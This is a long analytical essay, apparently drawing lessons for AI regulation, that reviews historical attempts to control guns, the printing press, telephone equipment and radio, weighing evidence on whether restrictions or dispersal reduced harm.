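Making a gun more effective for its user makes it more dangerous to the person shot. Anthony Braga and Philip Cook (2018) compared fatal and non-fatal shootings in Boston and found that shootings with larger-calibre guns were more often fatal, although the gunmen didn't seem to aim any better. They estimated that gun homicides would have been about 40 per cent lower if every attacker had used a small-calibre gun. The data come from one city, and attackers with larger-calibre guns might differ from other attackers in ways the police files didn't record.

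A few improvements did help third parties. Accurate guns send fewer stray bullets towards bystanders, and bullets that expand on impact are less likely to pass through one person and hit another. Makers have also sold locks and grip safeties that make a gun harder for a small child to fire.

Makers who went further had trouble with their customers. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, then facing lawsuits from several cities, agreed with the Clinton administration to add locks, develop guns that only an authorised user could fire, and hold its dealers to a code of conduct. Gun owners boycotted the company, its sales fell, and its British parent sold it the next year for a small fraction of what it had paid. Many owners saw the deal as a surrender to gun control, and some feared that electronics would fail in an emergency. Smith & Wesson lost money by trying to reduce misuse, unlike boilermakers,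 who could attract buyers by advertising that they prevented explosions.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

If makers won't reduce misuse, a government might restrict the technology. The most famous precedent comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth. He argued that the Japanese made and fought with large numbers of firearms in the sixteenth century, but turned away from them after 1637 and lived almost without guns for more than 200 years. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this the one successful reversal of technological change in history. Perrin thought it could encourage people who were trying to control nuclear weapons (passage reproduced by the Nippon Foundation). The historian Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, liked the story but doubted Perrin's wider conclusions.

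Japanese historians reject the story too. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their evidence, much of it from local gun counts. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 firearms and the warrior class only 200. The 955 households of one mountain district had 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. The ruler Hideyoshi's "sword hunt" order of 1588 also covered guns, but officials mainly enforced it against swords, to separate warriors from everyone else.

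Japan's rulers controlled guns without abolishing them. Farmers could have guns for hunting and for scaring animals off crops. Domains kept registers, and villages decided who could hold a gun. One village refused a man because it thought him selfish. An ordinance of 1610 made death the penalty for everyone in a village that used firearms in a dispute over land or water. Enomoto argues that violence stayed low because the state had taken over settling disputes, so villagers had less need to arm themselves against their neighbours.

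The government also controlled production. It made one town the only authorised centre for gunmaking in 1607 and later paid the smiths there a stipend whether or not they made guns. By about 1700 the output of the main gunmaking towns had dropped steeply, and the designs hardly changed. Japan could do this safely because it had no rivals. It fought no major foreign war between the 1590s and the nineteenth century, it admitted few foreign traders, and the ruling family had beaten its last serious domestic enemies by 1615. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese lords hurried to buy modern guns. The case shows that a single authority can halt a weapon's development while it has no competitors, but it gives little reason to think a country with competitors could do the same.

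American campaigners on both sides of the gun-control debate have used Perrin's version. Supporters of gun control treat it as an encouraging precedent, while David Kopel, a gun-rights advocate, argues that only an oppressive society could have achieved it. Both overlook the origin of Japan's present law. After the Second World War, the American-led occupation ordered the government to disarm civilians, and by March 1946 the police had collected almost 12,000 handguns and several hundred thousand rifles. An ordinance that year banned most civilian possession, and the current law, from 1958, developed out of it.

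### Australia after 1996

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within weeks Australia's governments agreed to ban most civilian ownership of semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and to register every gun. They also agreed to require each owner to give a genuine reason for having a gun, which could not be self-defence. The government bought back and destroyed about 650,000 guns, perhaps a fifth of the national stock.

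Gun deaths were already falling, and then fell faster. Simon Chapman and colleagues (2016) found that the rate declined by about 3 per cent a year from 1979 to 1996 and by about 5 per cent a year from 1997 to 2013. Suicides and homicides by other methods also fell faster after 1996, so the researchers said they couldn't tell how much of the change the law had caused.

Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill (2010) compared Australian states to try to separate the law's effect from the existing trend. Gun suicides fell further in states where owners had handed in more guns per head. They estimated that the buyback had cut gun suicides by almost 80 per cent, and found no sign that people had switched to other methods. Their estimate for gun homicide was similar but much less certain. Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran (2007), who both belonged to shooting organisations, projected the earlier trend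 forward and found no clear effect on gun homicide. Australia had few gun homicides to begin with, so even a large effect would be hard to detect.

The evidence on mass shootings looks stronger. Australia had 13 shootings with at least five victims killed in the 18 years up to and including Port Arthur, and none in the next 22. Then in 2018 a man killed six members of his family, and in December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach. One of the Bondi gunmen had a licence and owned his guns legally. The government responded by planning another buyback and tighter limits on ownership.

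Australia, like Japan, is an island with a small gun industry, so customs officers could stop much of the supply. Home-printed guns make that harder everywhere, because a file is much easier to smuggle than a rifle. The US state of New Jersey forbids anyone to send printable gun files to residents who aren't licensed manufacturers. A federal appeals court left that law standing in February 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circuit Affirms Ruling Dismissing Constitutional Challenge To N.J. 3D Gun Law* (2026).

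### What the American evidence can support

Guns now kill roughly 13 people per 100,000 each year in the United States, compared with about 2 in Canada, between 2 and 3 in Switzerland, about 1 in Australia, around 0.2 in England and Wales and well below 0.1 in Japan. These figures include suicides, which make up more than half of the American total and aren't misuse in the sense of harm to others. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of gun laws. The United States has more guns than people, but its rate of killings without guns is also higher than in most rich countries.

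Comparisons between American states are more informative, because the states change their laws at different times. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, spent a decade reviewing such comparisons. It published the fifth edition of *The Science of Gun Policy* in January 2026 and announced it as the project's last round of work (RAND 2026). The reviewers look for studies that follow states before and after a change in the law, with other states for comparison. They exclude studies that only compare strict states with lax ones at a single date. They then grade the evidence for each effect. The top grade, "supportive", requires at least three sound studies that find effects in the same direction and use at least two separate datasets.

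RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) reports that two kinds of gun law had reached RAND's highest evidence rating by 2020. Child-access laws, which hold owners responsible for guns that children can reach, reduce both deliberate and accidental shootings among young people. "Stand-your-ground" laws, which let people use deadly force in public without first trying to retreat, increase gun homicides. Bans on gun possession by people under domestic-violence restraining orders also appear to reduce killings of partners. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) describes the same pattern in the latest edition of RAND's review, where a few laws have consistent effects and many remain unproven.

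One objection is that some positive results must be flukes. The Trace (2024) counts more than 200 combinations of law and outcome in the review. If a researcher ran one test on each, and no law had any effect, about ten would still look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. RAND requires several studies, which reduces this risk but does not remove it, because many researchers rely on the same death records. States also tend to pass several gun laws together. Murphy and Morral (2026), in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, explain that researchers often respond by adding the laws up into an index, which treats very different laws as interchangeable.

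An unproven law may still work, because a modest number of lives saved in a small state would be hard to detect. Even so, the laws with the strongest evidence behind them cover how owners store guns and when they may shoot. These laws regulate users and require no change to the gun itself.

### The argument for dispersal

Open Source Defense thinks restriction is the wrong goal. Its *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment* (July 2026) argues that the constitutional right to bear arms rests on a general principle that many people should hold dangerous technology, and that "the bad things about that will be solved by the good things about ...". The group wants to extend this principle to AI. It also says gun rights are winning because their supporters have embraced the principle, and the courts offer some support for this claim. A federal appeals court recently struck down New Jersey's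 limits on semi-automatic rifles and large magazines, as Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Third Circuit Strikes Down New Jersey's Restrictions on Semi-Automatic Rifles* (2026) explains.

For guns, the principle implies that armed citizens prevent or stop enough violence to offset the violence that guns make possible. The number of defensive uses is very uncertain. In a 1993 telephone survey of about 5,000 American adults by Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz, 1.33 per cent said they had used a gun in self-defence in the past year, which implies about 2.5 million uses among some 190 million adults. David Hemenway, a public health researcher at Harvard, pointed out that small errors can greatly change such an estimate. If one respondent in 100 wrongly reported an incident, the true share would be 0.33 per cent and the total about 630,000. The government's survey of crime victims gives fewer than 100,000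 uses a year, but it probably misses some because interviewers ask about self-defence only after people say they were victims of a crime.

Even an accurate count would not settle the matter, because two people in a fight may each believe they are the defender. Hemenway and Sara Solnick (2015) used the victim survey to ask whether a gun protected people better than other responses. About 4 per cent of victims were injured after using a gun in self-defence, nearly the same as after all kinds of self-protection, including running away and calling for help. However, victims used a gun in self-defence in only 127 of the incidents, and they may tend to do so in the worst situations.

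Laws on carrying guns offer a more direct test. From the 1980s onwards, many states began to give a concealed-carry permit to almost anyone who met basic conditions. John Lott and David Mustard (1997) concluded that these laws deterred criminals and reduced violent crime. In 2004 a National Research Council panel found that such results changed with small adjustments to the statistical model. It declined to endorse them, though one member disagreed about the findings on murder. John Donohue, Abhay Aneja and Kyle Weber (2019) then compared each state that relaxed its law with a combination of other states whose earlier crime rates had followed a similar pattern. Ten years after the change, violent crime was about 13 to 15 per cent higher than in the comparison group. Gun theft probably contributes, since people who carry guns often leave them in cars.

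Recent trends don't fit a simple version of this finding. In the survey that Open Source Defense quotes, the share of people who ever carry a gun rose from 24.3 per cent in December 2024 to 29.8 per cent, and murder has fallen sharply in the United States since 2021. But murder rates depend on much else, and Donohue and colleagues estimated a difference from what would otherwise have happened, not from the year before. Privately owned guns do save some people, but the better studies suggest that wider carrying adds to violence overall, so for ordinary crime the benefits don't seem to outweigh the harms.

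The political case for dispersal is that a government that alone holds weapons may turn them on its people, so dispersal could be justified even if it led to a few extra murders a year. Dean argues in *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke* that a state monopoly of firearms produces tyranny, although he accepts that nuclear weapons are safer in a few hands. American history gives the fear some basis. After the Civil War, several Southern states barred Black people from owning guns without a licence, which left many of them defenceless against white attackers.

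But the attackers also used private weapons. At Colfax, Louisiana, in 1873, an armed white militia that answered to no government killed dozens of Black men, many of whom had guns too. Wide gun ownership has not reliably prevented dictatorship either, since many Iraqi households had guns under Saddam Hussein. Australia, Britain and Japan have had strict gun laws for decades and remain democracies. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2011) found that non-violent campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006 succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. People may take up arms mainly when their chances are already poor, so this doesn't prove that weapons are useless against a tyrant.

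Tokugawa Japan provides unexpected evidence for the political argument. Villagers often had more guns than the samurai who ruled them, and Enomoto describes an informal agreement that neither side would shoot at the other. Protesting farmers fired their guns as signals, and lords seldom fired on protesters, partly because they feared losing legitimacy. But the farmers held their guns under licence from a state that could punish a whole village for using them.

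## The printing press

A printing press seldom malfunctions in a dangerous way. In 1631 the king's printers in London left the word "not" out of the seventh commandment, so their Bible told readers to commit adultery. Readers noticed, a royal court fined the printers £300, and the next edition was correct. Rulers and clergy worried much more about misuse, which to them meant using a working press to print things they objected to. Several of their fears came true. Banned works got past their controls in some countries. In others the controls were effective, but they also did harm.

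### Which fears came true

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. Some early complaints were about morals and jobs. Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe near Venice, told the city's ruler in the early 1470s that printers were ruining scribes and selling lewd books so cheaply that even young girls were learning sin from Ovid. The ruler ignored him, as Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* recounts.

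Heresy was a more serious fear. The 30 works Martin Luther wrote between 1517 and 1520 sold more than 300,000 copies, according to Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2012). Rubin tested whether presses had helped to turn cities Protestant. He couldn't simply compare cities with and without presses, because printers preferred large, busy cities, which may have differed in their openness to Luther anyway. He therefore used each city's distance from Mainz. In the early decades only Gutenberg's associates and the men they had trained knew how to cast type, so cities near Mainz tended to get presses first, for reasons that had little to do with religion. Using only the differences in printing that distance predicts, and allowing for features such as city size and distance from Luther's Wittenberg, Rubin estimated that a press by 1500 made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant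 by 1530. The effect fell to 43.6 points by 1560 and 28.7 by 1600. The published version (2014) gives at least 29 points for 1600.

These estimates depend heavily on the adjustments. Without them, cities with presses were, if anything, less likely to have turned Protestant. Most of the variation also comes from the Holy Roman Empire, a collection of mainly German states in central Europe. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, doubt that assumptions drawn from Germany hold elsewhere. But few historians deny that cheap pamphlets helped Luther survive where earlier reformers had failed.

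The religious wars that the authorities had feared also broke out. The last great one in Germany, from 1618 to 1648, cut the population of some regions by as much as 30 per cent. Princes fought over land and power as well as doctrine, so nobody can say how much of this loss printing caused.

Few officials saw the danger in witch-hunting manuals. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, published *Malleus Maleficarum*. The book described witches as a conspiracy in league with the devil and told judges how to convict them, using torture and hearsay if necessary. Between 1450 and 1750 European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000, most of them women.

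Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024), in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, tested whether the manual helped to spread the trials, using the dates of first trials across 553 cities and of the book's 28 editions. A city's odds of starting trials were roughly 30 per cent higher when printers had issued nearly three editions in the previous ten years than when they had issued about one, the average. Trials in nearby cities also raised the odds. Only five of the nine cities that printed the book held any trials, which makes it less likely that witch-hunters' demand for the book explains the link.

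The evidence is weaker than it sounds because it depends on timing alone. Cities close to a place of printing were no more likely to start trials than distant ones. The researchers accounted for religious battles and bad weather, but anything else that made persecution more common in the same decades could have produced the same pattern.

### How licensing worked

Censors can examine a book before anyone prints it or suppress it afterwards, a distinction that Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books* traces to Roman church law. The popes tried examination first. In 1501 Alexander VI ordered printers in four German church provinces, including Mainz, to get approval for each book. In 1515 Leo X extended the rule to the whole Catholic world and threatened offenders with fines, excommunication and the burning of their stock. The rule did little to stop Luther's protest, which began two years later.

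The Church then drew up lists of forbidden books. The University of Paris published one in 1544, and Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index in 1559. Printers and booksellers could now look up which books to avoid, and inquisitors could search their shops for them. Later editions let some books circulate once censors had cut the offending passages. The Church kept the Index until 1966.

Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) draws a lesson for AI regulation from the decree of 1515. Leo could not control a machine that anyone could copy, so he controlled its output, and Brookings concludes that governments should likewise supervise the effects of AI instead of trying to control the technology. But England did control the machines for more than a century. In 1557 Queen Mary gave the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's book trade, a near-monopoly of printing and the power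 to search for illegal presses. The members had a commercial reason to use that power, because unlicensed printers took business from them. In 1586 the Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury, confined printing to London and the two universities and put churchmen in charge of licensing. Its decree of 1637 allowed only 20 master printers and four type-founders.

The system depended on a government strong enough to enforce it. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and output rose from fewer than 1,000 titles in 1640 to about 4,000 in 1642, the year civil war broke out. The political crisis probably prompted many of the pamphlets, so the sequence doesn't show that free printing caused the war. Parliament brought licensing back in 1643, and the Licensing Act of 1662 restored most of the old rules. When the House of Commons let the act lapse for good in 1695, its members complained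 mainly about the Stationers' monopoly, the fees and the searches of private houses, and said little about free speech.

### Why some controls leaked and others held

No authority in the Holy Roman Empire had enough power to control printing throughout it. In 1521 the emperor banned Luther's books, but the ruler of Saxony protected Luther and let printers there keep publishing him. Seizing shipments also achieved little. Books were heavy and easily damaged by damp, so a printer in Strasbourg who wanted to sell a Wittenberg pamphlet usually bought one copy and reprinted it instead of importing a batch.

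Authors could also publish abroad. The Inquisition banned Galileo's defence of the moving Earth in 1633, and a Latin translation appeared in Strasbourg two years later. Some forbidden books circulated secretly, while others came from presses beyond the censors' reach, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*.

Licensing worked better where one government controlled a market that printers wanted to sell in. *Church, Censorship and Reform in the Early Modern Hapsburg Netherlands*, a review in Reading Religion, reports that Spain tightened its censorship from the late 1550s and that two Antwerp printers couldn't get around it, even though they knew the Spanish trade well. Another Antwerp printer, Christophe Plantin, did very well by complying, publishing more than 40 editions of a single approved prayer book.

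The late arrival of Ottoman printing is poor evidence for or against bans, though it is supposed to show the most successful one. Sultan Bayezid II is said to have banned printing in 1485, and Selim I to have renewed the ban in 1515 on pain of death, which kept Muslims from printing for more than two centuries. No copy of either decree survives, and Kathryn Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) traces the story to European writers who repeated one another. Jewish printers were at work in Istanbul by the 1490s. When the sultan authorised a Muslim-run press in 1727, it issued only 17 titles in its first 15 years or so, and many copies went unsold. Readers may have preferred manuscripts, which a large scribal trade supplied.

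### What free printing gained and censorship cost

For its first half-century, the press was close to a pure case of creator-led iteration. It fell outside existing guild rules, and printers could set up almost anywhere without permission. The price of books fell by two thirds between 1450 and 1500.

Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, found that cities with a press by 1500 had grown no faster than others in the previous century, but grew about 20 percentage points more than similar cities between 1500 and 1600. Printed arithmetic books and merchants' manuals taught skills that traders could use, and the gains were concentrated in ports. When Dittmar used distance from Mainz as Rubin did, the estimate rose to 78 points, but this estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with almost no effect. The shared method also makes it hard to separate what printing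 did for trade from what it did through religion, although Dittmar's result holds when he accounts for distance from Wittenberg.

Scholarship in Italy declined under effective censorship. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, counted the works of university professors and academy members in today's library catalogues, including later editions. The median for published scholars active in Italy fell from 93 publications in 1470–1539 to 27 in 1680–1749, while the British median rose from 77 to 137.

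Italy also suffered plague, war and the loss of trade to the Atlantic ports, so Blasutto and de la Croix built a model in which each generation of authors draws ideas from the books it inherits, and printers choose between safe and unorthodox work. In the model, suppressing 18 per cent of unorthodox books cut the share of unorthodox authors from 52 to 29 per cent. Without censorship, their measure of average output per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher, whereas a steady national income would have raised it by only 12 per cent. About half of the loss from censorship came from talented people moving into safer subjects. These figures come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible, because an author who expects a ban has little reason to start the book.

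Two other studies suggest the same without relying on that model. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021) found in *Freedom of the Press?* that the indexes reduced the printing of forbidden authors, as the Church intended, but also slowed the spread of knowledge and the growth of cities. In a later summary, Becker and colleagues (2022) call censorship a "mixed blessing" for the Church, which suppressed dissent but lost creative minds. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, by Comino, Galasso and Graziano, examines the sudden tightening of Venetian censorship after 1547. It compares printers who had specialised in books the Church disliked with other printers, and finds a lasting effect on what Venice published.

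### What corrected the harms

Early printers competed with one another, but they sold whatever people would buy, so competition did not reliably correct errors the way defenders of a free press often expect it to. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth* tracked more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities between 1454 and 1600, and found that when an owner died early, new firms entered and competition stayed higher. The physician Johann Weyer published a long attack on witch trials in 1563, yet printers issued about half of all editions of Kramer's witch-hunting manual between 1574 and 1620. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit who had seen the trials himself, published another attack anonymously in a Protestant town. Such books gave sceptical judges arguments, but the killing went on for decades.

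Courts did more to stop it. From 1624 the high court in Paris reviewed every death sentence for witchcraft in its large district and overturned most of them. The Spanish Inquisition, which censored books severely, also restrained local witch-hunters after 1614. In the German lands, many small jurisdictions had no higher authority that could restrain them effectively. This fragmentation had kept the emperor from suppressing Luther's books, but it also left accused women with little protection from local magistrates. Doten-Snitker and colleagues found that self-governing cities had nearly six times the odds of starting trials, although the merchant cities of the Hanseatic League were much less likely to do so.

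English law replaced licensing with punishment after publication, which protected governments as much as it protected anyone harmed by a pamphlet. Courts could convict a printer of seditious libel for criticising ministers even if every word was true, and in 1719 the government hanged an 18-year-old printer, John Matthews, for a pamphlet supporting the exiled Stuart claimant to the throne. Private people could sue over lies about themselves, but nobody could sue on behalf of "witches" in general. The copyright act of 1710 protected authors and publishers against piracy but did not make books more accurate.

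Reputation helped in narrower fields. The Royal Society in London had a royal right to license its own publications, and in 1665 its council ordered members to review each issue of its new journal before it went to press. This early form of peer review grew out of a censor's power, but scholars now used that power over work in their own subject.

Much of the correction took a long time. The religious wars in Germany lasted, on and off, for about 130 years after Luther's protest. Witch trials became rare only around 1750, about 260 years after Kramer's book. Villagers, soldiers and accused women suffered most of the harm, and few of them had ever bought a book.

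### Were the censors wrong?

Censorship of print held for generations in Spain and Italy, so it isn't quite true that censors failed to stop the press. Many people believe that they failed and deserved to, and conclude that controls on new technology are futile or wrong. Transformer argues that such controls are futile because opponents of new technologies have rarely won.

The claim that controls are wrong has better support. Censors suppressed good astronomy, and they were poor judges of danger. Kramer's manual carried a papal bull against witchcraft and an endorsement from Cologne's theologians, so a licensing office would probably have approved it. Catholic censors later listed Weyer's attack on the witch trials in an index of forbidden books. A licenser tends to look for threats to the institution that employs him, and the people most at risk from Kramer's book had no say in licensing.

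The censors were right that printing would split the Church and help to start wars. Most people today still think the censors were wrong, because they value religious freedom and science more than obedience to Rome. Boiler inspection raised no such disagreement about values, since everyone agreed that explosions were harmful. The history of printing is therefore a much better guide to technologies whose alleged harm is the spread of ideas, such as broadcast propaganda or online speech, than to those where everyone agrees on what counts as harm.

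A dangerous book also does its damage through readers, who have to believe it and then act on it. This gave courts and critics time to respond, though they used it badly. England after licensing lapsed in 1695 is the best evidence that a country could do without it. Newspapers multiplied and the country didn't return to religious civil war, although supporters of the Stuarts rebelled in 1715 and 1745. But by 1695 England had a stable government and a century and a half of experience with religious conflict, and nobody knows how it would have fared without licensing in 1557.

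## Telephone and radio

The American telephone company AT&T and the US government both defended central control on engineering grounds. AT&T said that other firms' equipment would damage its network and injure its workers, but no good evidence of this ever appeared. Government officials said that radio stations would drown one another out without licences, which happened in 1926. In Germany, the government controlled radio partly to protect democracy, but the Nazis later took over that control.

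### The ban on outside equipment

Until the late 1960s most Americans rented their telephones from AT&T or one of its subsidiaries. In its tariffs, the terms of service it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), AT&T forbade customers to attach anything it had not supplied and claimed the right to cut off anyone who did.

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby couldn't overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold more than 125,000 of them since 1921. The company complained about AT&T's ban in 1948, and the FCC took seven years to dismiss the complaint. Judge Bazelon (1956) overturned that decision on appeal in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*. The FCC had found that the cup did no physical harm to the network, but objected that a speaker who pressed it against his face sounded fainter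 and slightly distorted to the person at the other end. Bazelon pointed out that a speaker who cupped his hand round the mouthpiece would sound much the same, and AT&T did not object to that. He held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

AT&T rewrote its tariff but still banned most connections. The next challenge came from Thomas Carter, a Texan who had invented a cradle that linked an ordinary telephone to a two-way radio. By 1966 he had sold about 3,500 of these Carterfones. AT&T argued that it was responsible for the whole system and therefore needed absolute control of every part. It said that divided responsibility would make faults harder to prevent, and that outside suppliers would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete.

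Writing for the FCC, Commissioner Johnson rejected both arguments in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968). The Carterfone did no harm, and AT&T had banned it without asking whether it did. AT&T could still set reasonable technical standards and exclude devices that caused actual harm. If it later improved the network, it could revise the standards, and owners of outdated devices would have to rebuild them or stop using them.

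AT&T responded with a new tariff that let customers connect other firms' equipment, but only through a protective device that AT&T supplied and charged for. The FCC let the tariff take effect without approving it and asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the network needed this protection.

The academy's panel found that the danger was real in principle. *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) explained that telephone workers handled cables with bare hands next to hundreds of live lines, so a badly wired device could expose them to a dangerous voltage. Too strong a signal could leak into other people's calls, and customers sending computer data had a reason to exceed the limit on signal strength because a stronger signal reduced their errors. A faulty dial could produce wrong numbers and wrong bills.

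The panel accepted two ways of preventing this. AT&T could keep supplying protective devices, or the government could set standards and enforce them by certifying equipment and its installers. The panel thought that makers who certified their own products would let marginal equipment onto the market. It also found some of AT&T's protective devices complicated and only marginally effective.

### Whether the harm appeared

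State regulators studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' own equipment and concluded in 1973 that the equipment had made telephone service worse. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the same data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*. The regulators had counted faults in customers' equipment without adequately comparing them with faults in AT&T's telephones, which also broke down.

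AT&T's own staff also struggled to find evidence of harm. Judge Oakes (1983), in *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, quoted an internal report, apparently from 1971, saying that the carriers found it "virtually impossible to cite cases of harm". Another, from 1972, noted that more and more customers were attaching unauthorised equipment, and that the company still had no evidence of harm to anyone. This is the most useful evidence in the dispute, because these customers presumably did not use the protective devices. If the devices had been preventing serious damage, some damage should have occurred where customers attached equipment without them.

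The evidence has limits. The academy's panel had warned that most experience came from large, skilled users, who might be more careful than the public. The FCC also assumed that an answering machine running on four batteries couldn't harm the network, but History of Computer Communications reports that, because of a design mistake, it could have done so in some circumstances. The maker agreed to add a protective circuit.

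AT&T also had a commercial reason to see danger in rivals' equipment. The protective device cost more than renting a telephone from AT&T, so rivals couldn't sell ordinary household telephones. AT&T required the device at an Atlanta hotel that had bought its switchboard directly from an outside manufacturer, but not at another hotel that leased the same brand through AT&T. A jury found that the company had opposed certification in bad faith, and awarded Litton, a competitor, about $92 million, tripled by law. AT&T maintained that it had sincerely tried to protect the network, and several state regulators had supported its position. The regulators had their own interest in the outcome, since they used high charges for business equipment to keep household bills low.

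In the federal government's separate case against AT&T, *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co* (1981), Judge Greene said the evidence indicated that the company had never found empirical support for its claim that the devices were necessary. He wrote this before AT&T had presented its defence. The company settled the following January and agreed to give up its local telephone companies.

In late 1975 the FCC replaced the compulsory devices with a registration programme, which became Part 68 of its rules. Once a manufacturer had shown that a model met technical limits designed to protect the network, customers could plug it in directly. The Fourth Circuit upheld the programme, which also covered equipment supplied by telephone companies, in *North Carolina Utilities Commission et al., Petitioners, v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). Part 68 is a clear example of shared oversight,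 because manufacturers could design what they liked as long as it was safe to connect, and the FCC didn't judge the quality of their telephones.

By the 1990s millions of Americans were connecting home computers to the telephone network through modems bought in shops, and the network kept working. The standard remained after the monopoly ended. In 2000 the FCC passed the job of setting the technical criteria to an industry council but did not abolish them, according to the FCC's *Common carrier services*. Experience since 1975 therefore shows that the network didn't need one company to supply all the equipment, but not that it would have been safe without a standard, because the FCC never let the general public connect equipment without one.

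### The Titanic and the crowded air

Radio stations can interfere with each other even when both work properly. When two transmitters use the same frequency, a receiver within range of both picks up a mixture of their signals. Early American operators had no legal way to settle who should give way, since anyone could transmit without a licence. The US Navy complained that amateurs were drowning out its messages.

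The *Titanic* sank in April 1912 and more than 1,500 people died. Another ship, the *Californian*, was perhaps 10 to 20 miles away, but its only radio operator had gone to bed. Newspapers wrongly reported that all the passengers were safe and that the ship was under tow, and many people blamed the error on amateurs muddling the messages. In July Congress required large passenger ships to carry enough operators to listen at all hours. In August it passed the Radio Act of 1912, which required a licence to transmit, gave priority to distress calls and confined amateurs to wavelengths of 200 metres or less.

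The July law addressed the *Californian*'s failure without requiring control over who could transmit, while the licences addressed interference. Creator-led iteration continued within the limits the government had set. Engineers thought the short wavelengths left to amateurs were nearly useless, but by 1923 amateurs were using them to exchange messages across the Atlantic.

When Congress passed the Radio Act, it didn't anticipate broadcasting, which spread quickly after 1920. Herbert Hoover, as Secretary of Commerce, assigned each station a frequency and hours, but a court ruled in 1923 that he couldn't refuse anyone a licence. In 1926 the Zenith company moved its Chicago station to a frequency he hadn't assigned. Another court ruled that he had no power to punish it, and the Justice Department agreed in July, so Hoover stopped assigning frequencies. Over the next seven months almost 200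 new stations went on the air, and existing ones changed frequency or raised their power. Justice Felix Frankfurter later wrote in a Supreme Court opinion that so many stations were broadcasting that none could be heard.

The Radio Act of 1927 created a commission that could refuse licences and had to grant them according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Under the Act, nobody could own a frequency. The commission moved most stations to new frequencies and forced dozens off the air, and reception improved.

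### Coase and Hazlett

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that Congress had mistaken a lack of property rights for a need for central licensing. Land is scarce too, and two farmers who plant the same field will ruin each other's crops, but governments usually define who owns the field and let owners sell it, rather than choosing each farmer on public-interest grounds.

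Suppose, with invented figures, that station B would gain $50,000 by raising its power, and that the interference would cost station A $30,000. If A owns the right to a clear signal, B can pay A $40,000 for permission, and both are better off. If B owns the right to transmit at high power, A would pay at most $30,000 to stop it, and B would refuse. B raises its power either way, and ownership determines only whether it has to pay A. As long as the rights are clear and bargaining is cheap, the frequency goes to the more valuable use.

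Another economist, Thomas Hazlett, wrote in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990) that before July 1926 broadcasters had in effect owned their frequencies on a first-come basis and had bought and sold stations with the frequency included. In the chaos that followed, an Illinois court was already restoring these rights when it ordered a newcomer to keep away from the frequency of the *Chicago Tribune*'s station because the *Tribune* had used it first. Hazlett thinks Congress acted to stop such rights from taking hold, which protected established broadcasters from new competitors and gave politicians influence over broadcasters.

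His account explains the timing well, but the orderly years before 1926 are weak evidence that courts could have managed alone, since Hoover's department had been assigning the frequencies. Court cases are also a slow remedy for interference. At night a medium-wave signal can travel hundreds of miles, so a listener may hear a whistle caused by several stations in different states. Thousands of listeners may be affected, but each suffers too little to have much reason to sue. Coase accepted that general regulation becomes more attractive when a problem involves so many people that they can't bargain. Ships in distress also need a frequency that nobody can buy for broadcasting.

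Later policy moved partway towards Coase. The FCC has auctioned many licences since 1994, mostly for mobile phones. Guatemala went further in 1996, letting private parties claim unused frequencies and trade the rights to them. Its mobile market grew quickly, but Indigenous communities couldn't afford to bid for radio frequencies, and in 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that the country had violated their freedom of expression. Even a market in frequencies needs somebody to define the rights and enforce them, so the case for a central register is much stronger than the case for letting officials choose broadcasters on their merits.

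### German radio before and after 1933

German officials had political as well as technical reasons for controlling radio. Revolutionaries had used military radio equipment to spread news of their uprising in November 1918, and officials in the new republic wanted to prevent that from happening again. The post office held a controlling share in broadcasting, and supervisors kept most party politics off the air. From about 1929 the government used radio to make its own case, while the Nazis had almost no access.

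Maja Adena and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, tested how radio affected the Nazi vote. They estimated the radio signal's strength in each district from the terrain and the position and power of the transmitters, then compared changes in Nazi support across districts. Because radio carried little politics before 1929, they could use earlier elections to check whether districts with good reception were already different. They found that during the period when Weimar governments controlled the broadcasts, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was better.

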